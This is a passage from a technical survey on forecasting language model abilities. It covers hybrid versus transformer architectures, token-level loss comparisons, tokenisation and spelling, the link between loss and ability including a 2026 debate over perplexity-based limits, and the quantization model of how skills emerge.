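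After the last stage of instruction training, the hybrid led Olmo 3 by 4.5 points on MMLU but scored 10.2 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where Olmo 3 scored 20.4. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the causes were the training data, which the institute had chosen for Olmo 3, and numerical settings in the software that runs the models. The hybrid's advantage after pretraining was a poor predictor of its advantage in the finished model.

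### Lower loss and the data coefficient

With only one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, the hybrid's lower loss could have been luck, so Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models at seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion parameters. They measured the loss of each at five points, from 10 to 160 training tokens per parameter. They then fitted the scaling law, with terms for size (A) and data (B), to the resulting 35 measurements per architecture.

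The hybrid had a lower data coefficient than the transformer (B = 83.7 against 94.9). If everything else in the formula were equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach a given loss, since matching the hybrid's B/D^β would require increasing D by a factor of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22). The two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap for A but not for B.

This result depends on Merrill and colleagues' decision to fix both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture. When they let the exponents vary, the interval for the transformer's B ran from 30 to 495, and the two designs were statistically indistinguishable. Their projected token savings come from the fit with varying exponents and are similarly uncertain. At 7 billion parameters, they estimate that a transformer needs 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid, with an interval from 0.91 to 3.47, which includes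 1, meaning no saving.

The fixed fit also predicts the large models' losses poorly. It gives the hybrid a slightly higher irreducible loss (1.597 against 1.569), which cancels the hybrid's advantage on data at that scale. With 7 billion parameters and the actual token counts, it predicts a loss of about 2.21 for both designs, but the real models reached 2.17 and 2.14. The free fit predicted the hybrid's loss almost exactly, although it shows a less clear difference in B than the fixed fit does.

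After observing these savings, Merrill and colleagues offered a theory of why greater expressivity should reduce loss to explain them. The theory is about loss in general and doesn't identify which tasks should improve.

A sharper test of that explanation is to turn off the setting for swaps, which should raise the hybrid's loss if its lower loss comes from tracking state. Turning it off didn't raise the loss, as the last row of the first table shows. At a billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.669 bits per byte with the setting on and 0.667 with it off. Bits per byte measures loss as the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, here benchmark answers on mathematics, code and general questions. At most sizes, the two versions were within about 0.01 of each other.

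Another ablation fits the theory better. At a billion parameters, hybrids with Mamba-2 layers, which can't express hard state tracking, scored 0.698, worse than the transformer's 0.682. Merrill and colleagues also point out that nobody has proved that their recurrent layers lose all their extra expressivity when the setting is off, so these layers may still solve some problems that transformers can't.

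Replacing an attention layer with this kind of recurrent layer changes several things at once, so there are other possible explanations. The recurrent layer has an output gate that the attention layer lacks. It also has a short convolution, which mixes each token's signals with those of the three tokens before it. Mamba-2 layers have a similar convolution, so the convolution can't be the whole explanation. Merrill and colleagues suggest that training may also be more stable with the recurrent layer. The placement and number of attention layers made relatively little difference. Hybrids with attention in half, a quarter or an eighth of their layers scored 0.674, 0.669 and 0.675.

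In a single ablation, the same coefficient determined whether small networks could follow 128 swaps but had almost no effect on how well larger networks predicted text. This matters for forecasting because a developer who compared only losses would have concluded that the setting was unnecessary.

### Comparing the two models token by token

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) looked for the source of the hybrid's advantage, which an average loss can't show. They gave the transformer, Olmo 3 7B, and the hybrid, Olmo Hybrid 7B, the same texts and recorded each model's loss on every token. They then subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's on each token and averaged the differences by type of token. The types were parts of speech in prose, and categories such as variable names, comments and brackets in Python, HTML and LaTeX.

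They started from the theory, expecting attention to do well where the next token repeats earlier text or closes something already open, and recurrence to help where the next token depends on a situation that has changed during the text. These predictions are about kinds of text, so they are more specific than a prediction about average loss but less specific than a prediction that a model will pass or fail a test.

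The results best supported the prediction about repeated text. The hybrid's advantage at the end of training averaged 0.032 nats over all tokens, so the hybrid typically gave the correct token about 3% more probability. The advantage was only 0.0025 nats for tokens that completed a five-token sequence from earlier in the text, and it approached zero for longer repetitions.

The hybrid's advantage was larger on content words, such as nouns and main verbs (0.038 nats), than on function words, such as "the" and "of" (0.024 nats). When Li and Merrill adjusted for token frequency, difficulty and other factors, using 62 million tokens, the difference between the two classes shrank from 0.015 to about 0.0035 nats but remained statistically clear. Their regression explains only 0.2% of the variation between individual tokens, so word class accounts for little of it. They tentatively suggested, after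 seeing the result, that a better representation of the text can help more with nouns than with a small class such as articles, because knowing that the next word is a noun still leaves thousands of candidates.

In all seven collections of text, the hybrid's advantage over the transformer was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones, and the difference was clear in six. The evidence that the transformer predicts closing brackets better than the hybrid comes from an artificial test. Li and Merrill opened a bracket or an HTML tag, added between 32 and 1,024 tokens of filler, and measured the loss on the token that closed it. The transformer had the lower loss at every distance.

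The hybrid did better than the transformer on two other artificial tests. In one, the text introduces a man and a woman with different roles, and the model later has to choose "he" or "she" for one of the roles. In the other, entity tracking, the text gives two people different attributes, and the model later has to identify which person has a particular one. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances.

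The hybrid succeeded at entity tracking, as predicted, but the reason is less certain. Nothing changes between the introduction and the question, so the model has no updates to apply in order. In principle, attention could look up the sentence that mentions the attribute. The proofs about swaps don't rule this out for a transformer, so they can't explain why Olmo 3 failed.

Li and Merrill repeated the analysis of natural text on a second pair of models from NVIDIA, a transformer and a hybrid with about 8 billion parameters each. They found the same patterns for content words, brackets and repeated text. The hybrid's recurrent layers are Mamba-2, which can't swap stored values, so the patterns seem to come from something that recurrent layers have in common rather than from the ability to track swaps. The two models also differ in normalisation, position signals and activation functions, so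 the comparison can't show that recurrence alone is responsible.

### Small tasks as a guide to large models

Testing a design by training a 7-billion-parameter model is expensive, so researchers try to use small artificial tasks to predict how designs will perform at scale. The best-known of these tasks is associative recall, in which a text pairs keys with values and the model has to supply the value when a key appears again.

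Some designs that replaced attention with gated convolutions solved the original small version of this task perfectly but predicted real text less well than transformers. *Zoology* (Arora et al., 2024) compared 17 language models and attributed 82% of that deficit to recall of things mentioned earlier in the text. It then introduced a harder version of the task, with many queries per text, on which the designs differed as they did on real text. Merrill and colleagues cite this work as a reason to keep some attention in a hybrid. The harder version was built after the deficit was already known, but later designers could use it to predict such deficits in advance.

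In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Poli and co-authors combined several such tasks, including recall, compression and selective copying, into a suite called MAD. They found that MAD scores correlated with the losses of more than 500 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A designer can therefore use these small tasks to forecast a large model's loss before training it, but can't tell from this correlation which abilities the model will have.

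Zeyuan Allen-Zhu used a similar approach in 2025 to study Canon layers. A Canon layer adds to each token a weighted sum of the signals from the few tokens next to it, much like the short convolution in Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers. On artificial tasks designed to isolate single abilities, adding these layers roughly doubled the number of reasoning steps a model could handle, so in this case the small tasks did identify a specific ability that improved. Allen-Zhu used artificial tasks because noise dominates comparisons of real language models at the scale universities can afford, about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The same noise makes it hard to check whether the results from the small tasks hold for real language models.

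Results from a small task can also mislead if the task is too specific. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, Mamba networks and hybrids of about 150 million parameters on two kinds of recall. In one, the model sees a pair of tokens and must reproduce the three tokens that followed that pair earlier in the text. Hybrids learned this with less data than transformers and about a tenth of the data that pure Mamba networks needed. One attention layer after every four Mamba layers was enough for a large improvement. After training on texts of up to 100 tokens, the hybrids also remained accurate on much longer ones, where a standard transformer did poorly.

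The second task was to report the position of a given token in the text, and the transformers did better at it than the hybrids. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that networks with Mamba layers first learned the positions at the beginning and end of the text and then gradually learned the middle, while transformers learned all positions at about the same rate. They arrived at this explanation by studying the networks after training. Both tasks count as recall, but someone who had tried only the first would have forecast the wrong winner on the second.

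The type of position signal also mattered. Without a position signal, transformers needed as much data as Mamba networks on the first task. A prediction about "transformers" may therefore hold only for those with certain position signals.

Li and Merrill suggest taking more specific measurements from ordinary small training runs instead. They rescored three billion-parameter models from the Olmo project: a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent network scored about the same across all tokens. The recurrent network did better on content words outside repeated passages but worse, by 0.10 to 0.20 nats, on repeated five-token sequences. Theorists had predicted this weakness in recall, which the average over all tokens did not show.

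Li and Merrill also compared the 7-billion-parameter models on content words outside repeated passages. The hybrid's advantage on these words was about twice its advantage on all tokens (0.065 nats against 0.032). They had chosen the word types with the help of the finished models, so the 0.065 figure partly reflects that choice. But the advantage was also larger on these words than on all tokens at all 29 earlier checkpoints, which they had not used to choose the word types.

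### Tokenisation and spelling

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser divides it into tokens and replaces each with a number. "Strawberry" might become two tokens, "straw" and "berry", whose numbers don't indicate which letters they contain. This is the usual explanation for why models that could pass difficult exams miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

Tokenisation makes spelling hard to learn from ordinary text, but it doesn't make spelling impossible in the way that fixed depth rules out long sequences of swaps. A token always has the same letters, so a model could store the spelling of every token in its parameters. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to a lack of information. A word determines its letters completely, but the text around it contains almost no information about them, because people rarely mention how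 a familiar word is spelled. In the terms used here, the ability is suppressed because models are slow to learn it during training.

A model should therefore learn letters late, and even later if its tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, because there are more spellings to learn and each token appears less often. Cosma and colleagues tested these predictions with made-up words of four, six or eight letters and vocabularies of 256 to about 33,000 tokens. They trained transformers with 10 million parameters on 19 tasks, 7 on whole words and 12 on letters, such as removing a given letter from a sentence or writing the sentence backwards. None of the tasks involved counting, so a failure would suggest that the model didn't know the letters.

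Models failed the letter tasks for much of training and then improved suddenly. Models with larger vocabularies improved later. Cosma and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which describes how a network that keeps gaining links changes abruptly from scattered fragments into one large connected piece. Here the links are between tokens and letters. Lubana and co-authors had already used percolation to explain how models learn which properties belong to which concepts. The general shape of the result for this specific group of abilities therefore followed from an existing theory.

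Cosma and colleagues then added a small module that lets each token attend to its own letters, and left the tokens unchanged. With the module, the models improved on the letter tasks early in training, at a point that hardly depended on vocabulary size. This is good evidence that the models had struggled because they lacked access to the letters. The models were tiny and the vocabulary was artificial, but the module also helped on Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 tokenisers.

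Changing the training can also help models learn spelling. *StochasTok* varied how the tokeniser split the same text during pretraining, so a word might appear sometimes whole and sometimes in pieces. Models trained this way learned details of spelling that models trained with fixed tokenisation did not. A forecast based only on the tokeniser would have missed this difference.

In deployed models, the weakness has been uneven. On *CharBench* (2025), which tests counting letters and finding their positions in words, leading models averaged 50.3%. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the best models gave the right answer for "strawberry" but could still get misspelled or made-up words wrong. The same paper presents evidence that developers had trained some models on the strawberry question itself, in which case a correct answer to it no longer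 showed that a model could count letters in general.

In the largest test of the constraint, *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted Olmo 3 7B into a model that reads and writes bytes instead of tokens. For English text, bytes are individual characters. A small recurrent network reads the bytes and groups them into patches, the original transformer processes the patches, and another recurrent network turns the results back into bytes. The conversion took 39.3 billion tokens of training, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

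Bolmo, a version of Olmo 3 converted to read bytes instead of tokens, was much better than the original at understanding characters and slightly better on average at code. It scored close to Olmo 3 on most other benchmarks. Many researchers had blamed tokens for the weakness with characters before anyone built Bolmo, so the improvement in this particular ability was predicted in advance, and it appeared in a full-sized model. The bytes may not account for the whole improvement, because Minixhofer and colleagues also trained Bolmo on examples in the style of CUTE, a test of character understanding.

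## Whether models with equal loss have equal abilities

The Olmo hybrid had a lower loss than the matching transformer and also did better on most benchmarks. The lower loss alone may explain those gains. If any two models with the same pretraining loss had the same abilities, a forecaster could ignore state tracking, recall and every other architectural feature, and just predict the loss and look up what earlier models with that loss could do. Architecture would still affect how much training a model needs to reach a given loss, but not which abilities it has at that loss.

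### Predicting one loss from another

The main evidence for this view comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They measured each checkpoint's loss on ordinary text and on nine multiple-choice tests of common sense and exam knowledge, including MMLU. For the tests, they counted only the loss on the correct answer. They then fitted a curve from one loss to the other, a relationship known as loss-to-loss scaling:

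$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

L_x is a model's loss on one collection of text, and L_y is the same model's loss on another. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on a given dataset could reach on each collection. The other two constants, K and κ, set the curve's slope and bend. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line, and reducing L_x by 0.1 reduces L_y by 0.1 × K.

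Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part of the training recipe at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicate documents shifted it slightly. Changing the tokeniser made little difference once they measured loss per byte instead of per token. Changing the model size, input length or optimiser settings made almost no difference.

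Architecture also had little effect. Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (a recurrent network) followed nearly the same curve when trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models with similar training losses on the same data will perform similarly on other tasks.

This is strong evidence about losses but weaker evidence about abilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to the right answer to a question. It gets the question right if the most probable wrong answer has 25% and wrong if that answer has 40%, but its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one Mamba model never did better than guessing, yet the curve fitted its loss as well as it did elsewhere. A forecaster could have predicted that loss accurately throughout training without learning when, or whether, the model would be able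 to answer the questions.

Neither Mamba nor a transformer can track long sequences of swaps, so comparing Mamba with Llama can't show whether that ability depends on architecture. The two designs do differ in how well they recall information from their context, but the test questions are short and mostly draw on knowledge stored in the parameters. Theory would therefore have predicted their similar results on these tests.

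The finding about data has independent support. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. They compared benchmark scores because losses can't be compared between models trained on different datasets. For the same reason, a forecaster can't take the loss at which one company's model acquired an ability and apply it to another company's model.

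### The perplexity-capability correspondence

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) generalize the result. Their perplexity-capability correspondence is the principle that, with the training data held fixed, "models of the same perplexity obtain the same capabilities". Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so models with equal loss on the same tokens also have equal perplexity. The correspondence is a broader claim than the one Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested, because it covers capabilities in general rather than losses on nine tests.

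Lourie and colleagues assume the principle, without trying to prove it, so that they can choose between designs by loss alone. One example is where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. They fit scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, check them on models of up to 268 million, and find that normalising before each block works better as models grow. The assumption seems safe for a choice like this, because no one has a theory that predicts a particular new ability from moving a normalisation layer. Replacing attention with recurrence is different, because the theory does predict particular abilities from that change.

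Even if models with equal loss always have equal abilities, a forecaster can only use this to predict a new model's abilities from those of an older model with the same loss. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities at a given perplexity can be hard to know in advance. A developer who has tested a transformer could predict what a hybrid with the same loss will do, but would have no reference for a loss that no model has reached.

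### Loss thresholds

In 2024, Du and co-authors proposed using loss to explain emergent abilities. They compared transformers of different sizes that shared an architecture, a tokeniser and a training dataset, and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, after which they improved. This happened with both smooth and all-or-nothing measures of performance. They therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher losses and present at lower ones.

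GPT-3 learned arithmetic with about a fifth of the computation that LaMDA needed, perhaps because the ability appears at a certain loss and GPT-3 reached that loss with less computation. Comparing the two models' losses can't test this, because OpenAI and Google used different data and tokenisers.

A more important limit of the account here is that Du and co-authors kept the architecture fixed, so they could not show that a transformer and a recurrent network have the same threshold for the same task. Theory implies that a transformer has no threshold at all on long sequences of swaps. Without other evidence of where a threshold lies, such as a proof or a measurement inside the network, a forecaster can locate it only after a model has crossed it.

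### Evidence that equal loss is not enough

Liu and co-authors showed in 2023 that models can have identical losses but perform differently on later tasks. They used simplified datasets on which a network can reach the lowest possible loss. Training past that point, enlarging the network or changing the training algorithm left the loss the same but changed performance on other tasks. Large language models never get that close to the minimum on real text, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that size and optimiser settings made little difference in that setting. The experiment therefore shows that equal loss does not guarantee equal abilities, but it gives little evidence of how often models with equal loss differ in practice.

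Another reason a lower loss need not mean more correct answers is that loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. For example, on questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33. A model that is right 92% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99% has a higher average loss, 0.38, because each mistake adds so much to the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that a more confident model has the lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. The paper also proves that if a compact transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity and still makes a mistake.

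Loss on general text is a poor guide to which finished model reasons best. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict how 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters would rank on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Ranking the models by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text gave a rank correlation of 0.36 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

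They then ran each model on worked solutions written by three stronger models and recorded its predictions at every token. From these predictions they calculated 80 measures, such as how often the model's most probable token matched the one in the solution, with extra weight on rare tokens. A combination of the measures, chosen on four of the benchmarks, gave an average correlation of 0.81 on the other two. When limited to one measure, the selection procedure most often picked agreement on rare tokens.

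The 18 models differ in training data, tokeniser and later training as well as in design, so the low correlation doesn't contradict a principle that holds only for fixed data. But a forecaster comparing models from different companies faces the same differences that Patel and colleagues did, and loss on web text is not much use for that comparison.

### The exchange over perplexity in late 2026

The question became a matter of policy on 22 November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety limits. Pachocki starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens can have short codes. He argues that training a better compressor produces most of a model's intelligence, and that other techniques mainly harness it.

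OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

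This is a forecast from a loss threshold, but it doesn't name a task or test, so no one could score it the way Howe scored predictions of copying. The mathematical results were also matched to a loss only after they had appeared. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

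The loss itself was also hard to predict from the published trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have predicted a loss of 0.76 around the start of 2030, but OpenAI reached it by November 2026.

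The break may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the METR analysis, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the break reflects a backlog of improvements and unused computation, and the faster rate may not last. Someone could then have anticipated the break by knowing how OpenAI was allocating its resources, but not from the loss curve alone.

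Some of the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. A tokeniser that splits the same code into fewer tokens makes each token harder to predict. If the new one used 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 under the old one, and some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would disappear. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, while Don't Worry About the Vase considers one possible but doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small.

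Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. The most important drawback for forecasting is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

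| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and their scores differed less, at 130, 133 and 140.

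These figures show that finished models with equal pretraining loss can have very different abilities, even when they come from the same company. They leave open whether two architectures with equal loss have the same abilities straight after pretraining, because Kaplan's comparisons reflect differences in later training.

Chain of thought helps explain why models with equal loss can have different abilities. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki's post notes that it doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. But it lets a transformer get past the limit of fixed depth, one of the main architectural constraints on reasoning. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

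According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki listed four difficulties with the proposal: advances outside pretraining, comparisons between companies, the measure's distance from practical tests, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to scale up reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Such a limit would also make loss even less useful to forecasters, since more of the progress would happen after loss was measured.

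### Equal averages and unequal tokens

The evidence that loss corresponds to ability and the evidence for architectural differences could both be right if they concern different tokens. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts some kinds of token better and others worse.

Larsen and colleagues, discussing how a company might cheat on a perplexity limit, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Even a milder handicap can distort a comparison. If 1% of tokens contain a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion, its average loss rises by 0.21. This handicap would barely affect the model's reasoning, but the increase is nearly as large as the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing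 new mathematics.

An important ability can also have almost no effect on average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand can be predicted only by tracking a value that changes among five possibilities. A model that guesses has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, on each of those tokens, while a model that tracks the value perfectly has a loss of zero. Their average losses therefore differ by 0.0016. The Olmo hybrid's overall lead over its transformer was twenty times as large. One in a thousand is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much ordinary text requires this kind of tracking, but a forecaster who looks only at average loss could easily miss the ability.

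The best measurement supporting this explanation comes from Li and Merrill. Their billion-parameter transformer and recurrent network had about the same average loss but differed on repeated sequences. Patel and colleagues found a preference for rare tokens, which also fits this explanation, although their models differ in much more than architecture.

The two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models fit the correspondence between loss and ability less well, because the hybrid finished pretraining with lower loss but worse code scores. The models shared a training recipe, so different data is an unlikely explanation. But with only one model of each design, the result could be due to chance or the format of the tests.

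None of these results shows that two models with equal loss differ in state tracking, the ability for which the theory is most exact. Merrill and colleagues came closest when they ablated the setting that lets recurrent layers swap stored values. This barely changed the loss of the billion-parameter hybrids, but they did not report how those hybrids handled swaps.

A decisive experiment would train transformers, and hybrids with the setting on and off, on the same text with the same tokeniser, using several seeds for each design. Researchers would then compare checkpoints with equal loss on held-out text, rather than equal amounts of training data. Before testing, they would record which tasks should show differences between the designs (long sequences of swaps, long lists to recall, and the two combined) and which should not (exam questions like those in MMLU). If the correspondence between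 loss and ability holds in general, the designs should differ no more than seeds of the same design do on any of these tasks. If it holds only for averages, exam scores should be similar across designs, but the hybrids with the setting on should perform differently from the other models on the swaps.

Researchers would need to run the swap tests twice, once on the pretrained models and once after giving each model the same short training on swap programs. Ordinary text may contain too few examples to teach any of the models to follow 128 swaps, in which case they would all fail the first test and equal loss would appear to mean equal abilities. If only the hybrids with the setting on then passed the second test, equal loss would be a fair guide to the models' abilities at the end of pretraining but would not reliably show what later training could add.

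## How parameters, data and computation are divided among abilities

To predict individual abilities from average loss, a forecaster needs a theory of how that loss divides among them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes one in which the time an ability appears depends mainly on how often the training text requires it. A forecaster who knew that frequency could calculate the time in advance.

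### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be a fact, such as the capital of a country, or a procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has. Training finds the most useful skills first, which are the ones that the most tokens depend on. If we number the skills from most to least frequent, the share of tokens that depend on skill k follows a power law:

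$$p_k=\frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The exponent α sets how fast the frequencies fall, and the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1.

Michaud and colleagues also assume that a model needs some number T of relevant examples to learn a skill. A training text of D tokens contains about D × p_k tokens that depend on skill k, so the model can learn the skill once D reaches T/p_k.

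Suppose α is 1, which makes p_k = 0.608/k², and T is 1,000. Skill 1 accounts for 61% of all tokens, so the model learns it after about 1,600 tokens. Skill 500 accounts for one token in about 411,000, so the model learns it after about 410 million tokens. Skill 1,000 is a quarter as common as skill 500, so the model learns it after about 1.6 billion tokens.

These arrivals are sudden, but the average loss still falls smoothly. If having a skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by 2 nats, learning skill 500 lowers the average by about 0.000005, which no one would notice on a loss curve. Let b be the loss on tokens whose skill the model lacks, and a the loss on tokens whose skill it has. Adding up the skills still missing after the first n gives

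$$L_n\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

which is a power law like the terms in a scaling law. In the example, halving the part of the loss above a takes twice as many skills and therefore four times as much text.

Model size can also limit which skills a model learns. If every skill takes C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C skills. At 20,000 parameters per skill, a 5-million-parameter model would be full after 250 skills and would never learn skill 500, however much text it was trained on. Training repeatedly on the same text also has limited value. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this model of skills to repeated data and argues that extra passes create no new rare skills, so the number of skills depends on both parameters and unique text.

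The theory predicts that loss falls with exponent α as parameters grow and α/(α+1) as data grows, which researchers can test without identifying any skills. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.339 for parameters, which implies 0.253 for data, and they estimated 0.285. The agreement is fair, but it is weak evidence for discrete skills because several other theories derive power laws without them, for instance from the geometry of the data.

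### From parity problems to language

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to satisfy its assumptions. In each of 500 subtasks, a small version of the parity problem from *Perceptrons*, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Separate control bits showed which subtask applied. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

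The average loss fell smoothly, as predicted. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The mechanism therefore works when the data has the right structure, but these results don't show whether language has that structure.

The evidence from language is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared losses on about 10 million tokens across the Pythia models, a family of transformers of different sizes trained on the same text. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The theory is consistent with this if most tokens depend on several skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sudden drops could also be noise, because there was only one run per size.

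Michaud and colleagues then tried to find the skills and count how often text uses them. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how training on each token would change the model's parameters. They grouped tokens with similar changes, reasoning that the model probably uses the same internal machinery to predict them. Many groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about 1.24. The loss curve implied a slope of 1.083, which is compatible because they put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more.

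That much uncertainty strongly affects forecasts of rare skills. The table shows when two skills would emerge under different slopes, with T fixed at 1,000.

| Source of the slope | Slope (α + 1) | Skill 500 | Skill 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2 | 410 million tokens | 1.6 quadrillion tokens |
| Loss of the Pythia models | 1.083 | 11 million | 40 billion |
| Sizes of the groups | 1.24 | 11 million | 130 billion |
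| Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for parameters | 1.339 | 15 million | 380 billion |

The three measured slopes give similar estimates for skill 500, but their estimates for the millionth skill differ by a factor of almost ten, before accounting for uncertainty about T.

### Predicting when each skill appears

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) used the same parity problems to make numerical forecasts of individual skills. They replaced the network with a simplified model in which each skill is already built in and training only has to increase its strength. The strength of skill k is the product of two adjustable numbers. While both are small, neither changes much, but growth in one speeds up growth in the other. The strength therefore stays near zero, rises quickly and then levels off at its target S:

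$$\frac{R_k(t)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta\,p_k B^2 S\,t}}$$

R_k(t) is the strength of skill k after training time t, and η is the learning rate. The skill's frequency p_k multiplies t, so a skill half as frequent takes twice as long to appear.

A real network has to discover each skill, which takes longer than strengthening one that is built in. The factor B² corrects for this. Nam and colleagues estimated it by training a network on a single skill, and found that 1/22 fitted well. In the same way, they estimated that one skill takes about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. They used these figures to predict what a network would do with five skills.

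The five skills' frequencies had α = 0.6, so the most frequent skill made up 59% of the examples and the rarest 4.5%. If the network needs 800 examples to learn each skill, it should master the most frequent with a training set of about 1,350 examples and the rarest with about 17,700. The skills appeared close to the predicted points as the training set, training time or number of neurons increased.

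The network took longer than predicted to perfect a skill after first acquiring it, and it improved more abruptly than predicted as data increased. The results for the number of neurons varied most from run to run, because a network occasionally learned a rarer skill before a more frequent one. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five skills with α = 0.9. They checked only the relative timing. The time to learn the kth skill grew as k^1.9, as predicted, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long as the first.

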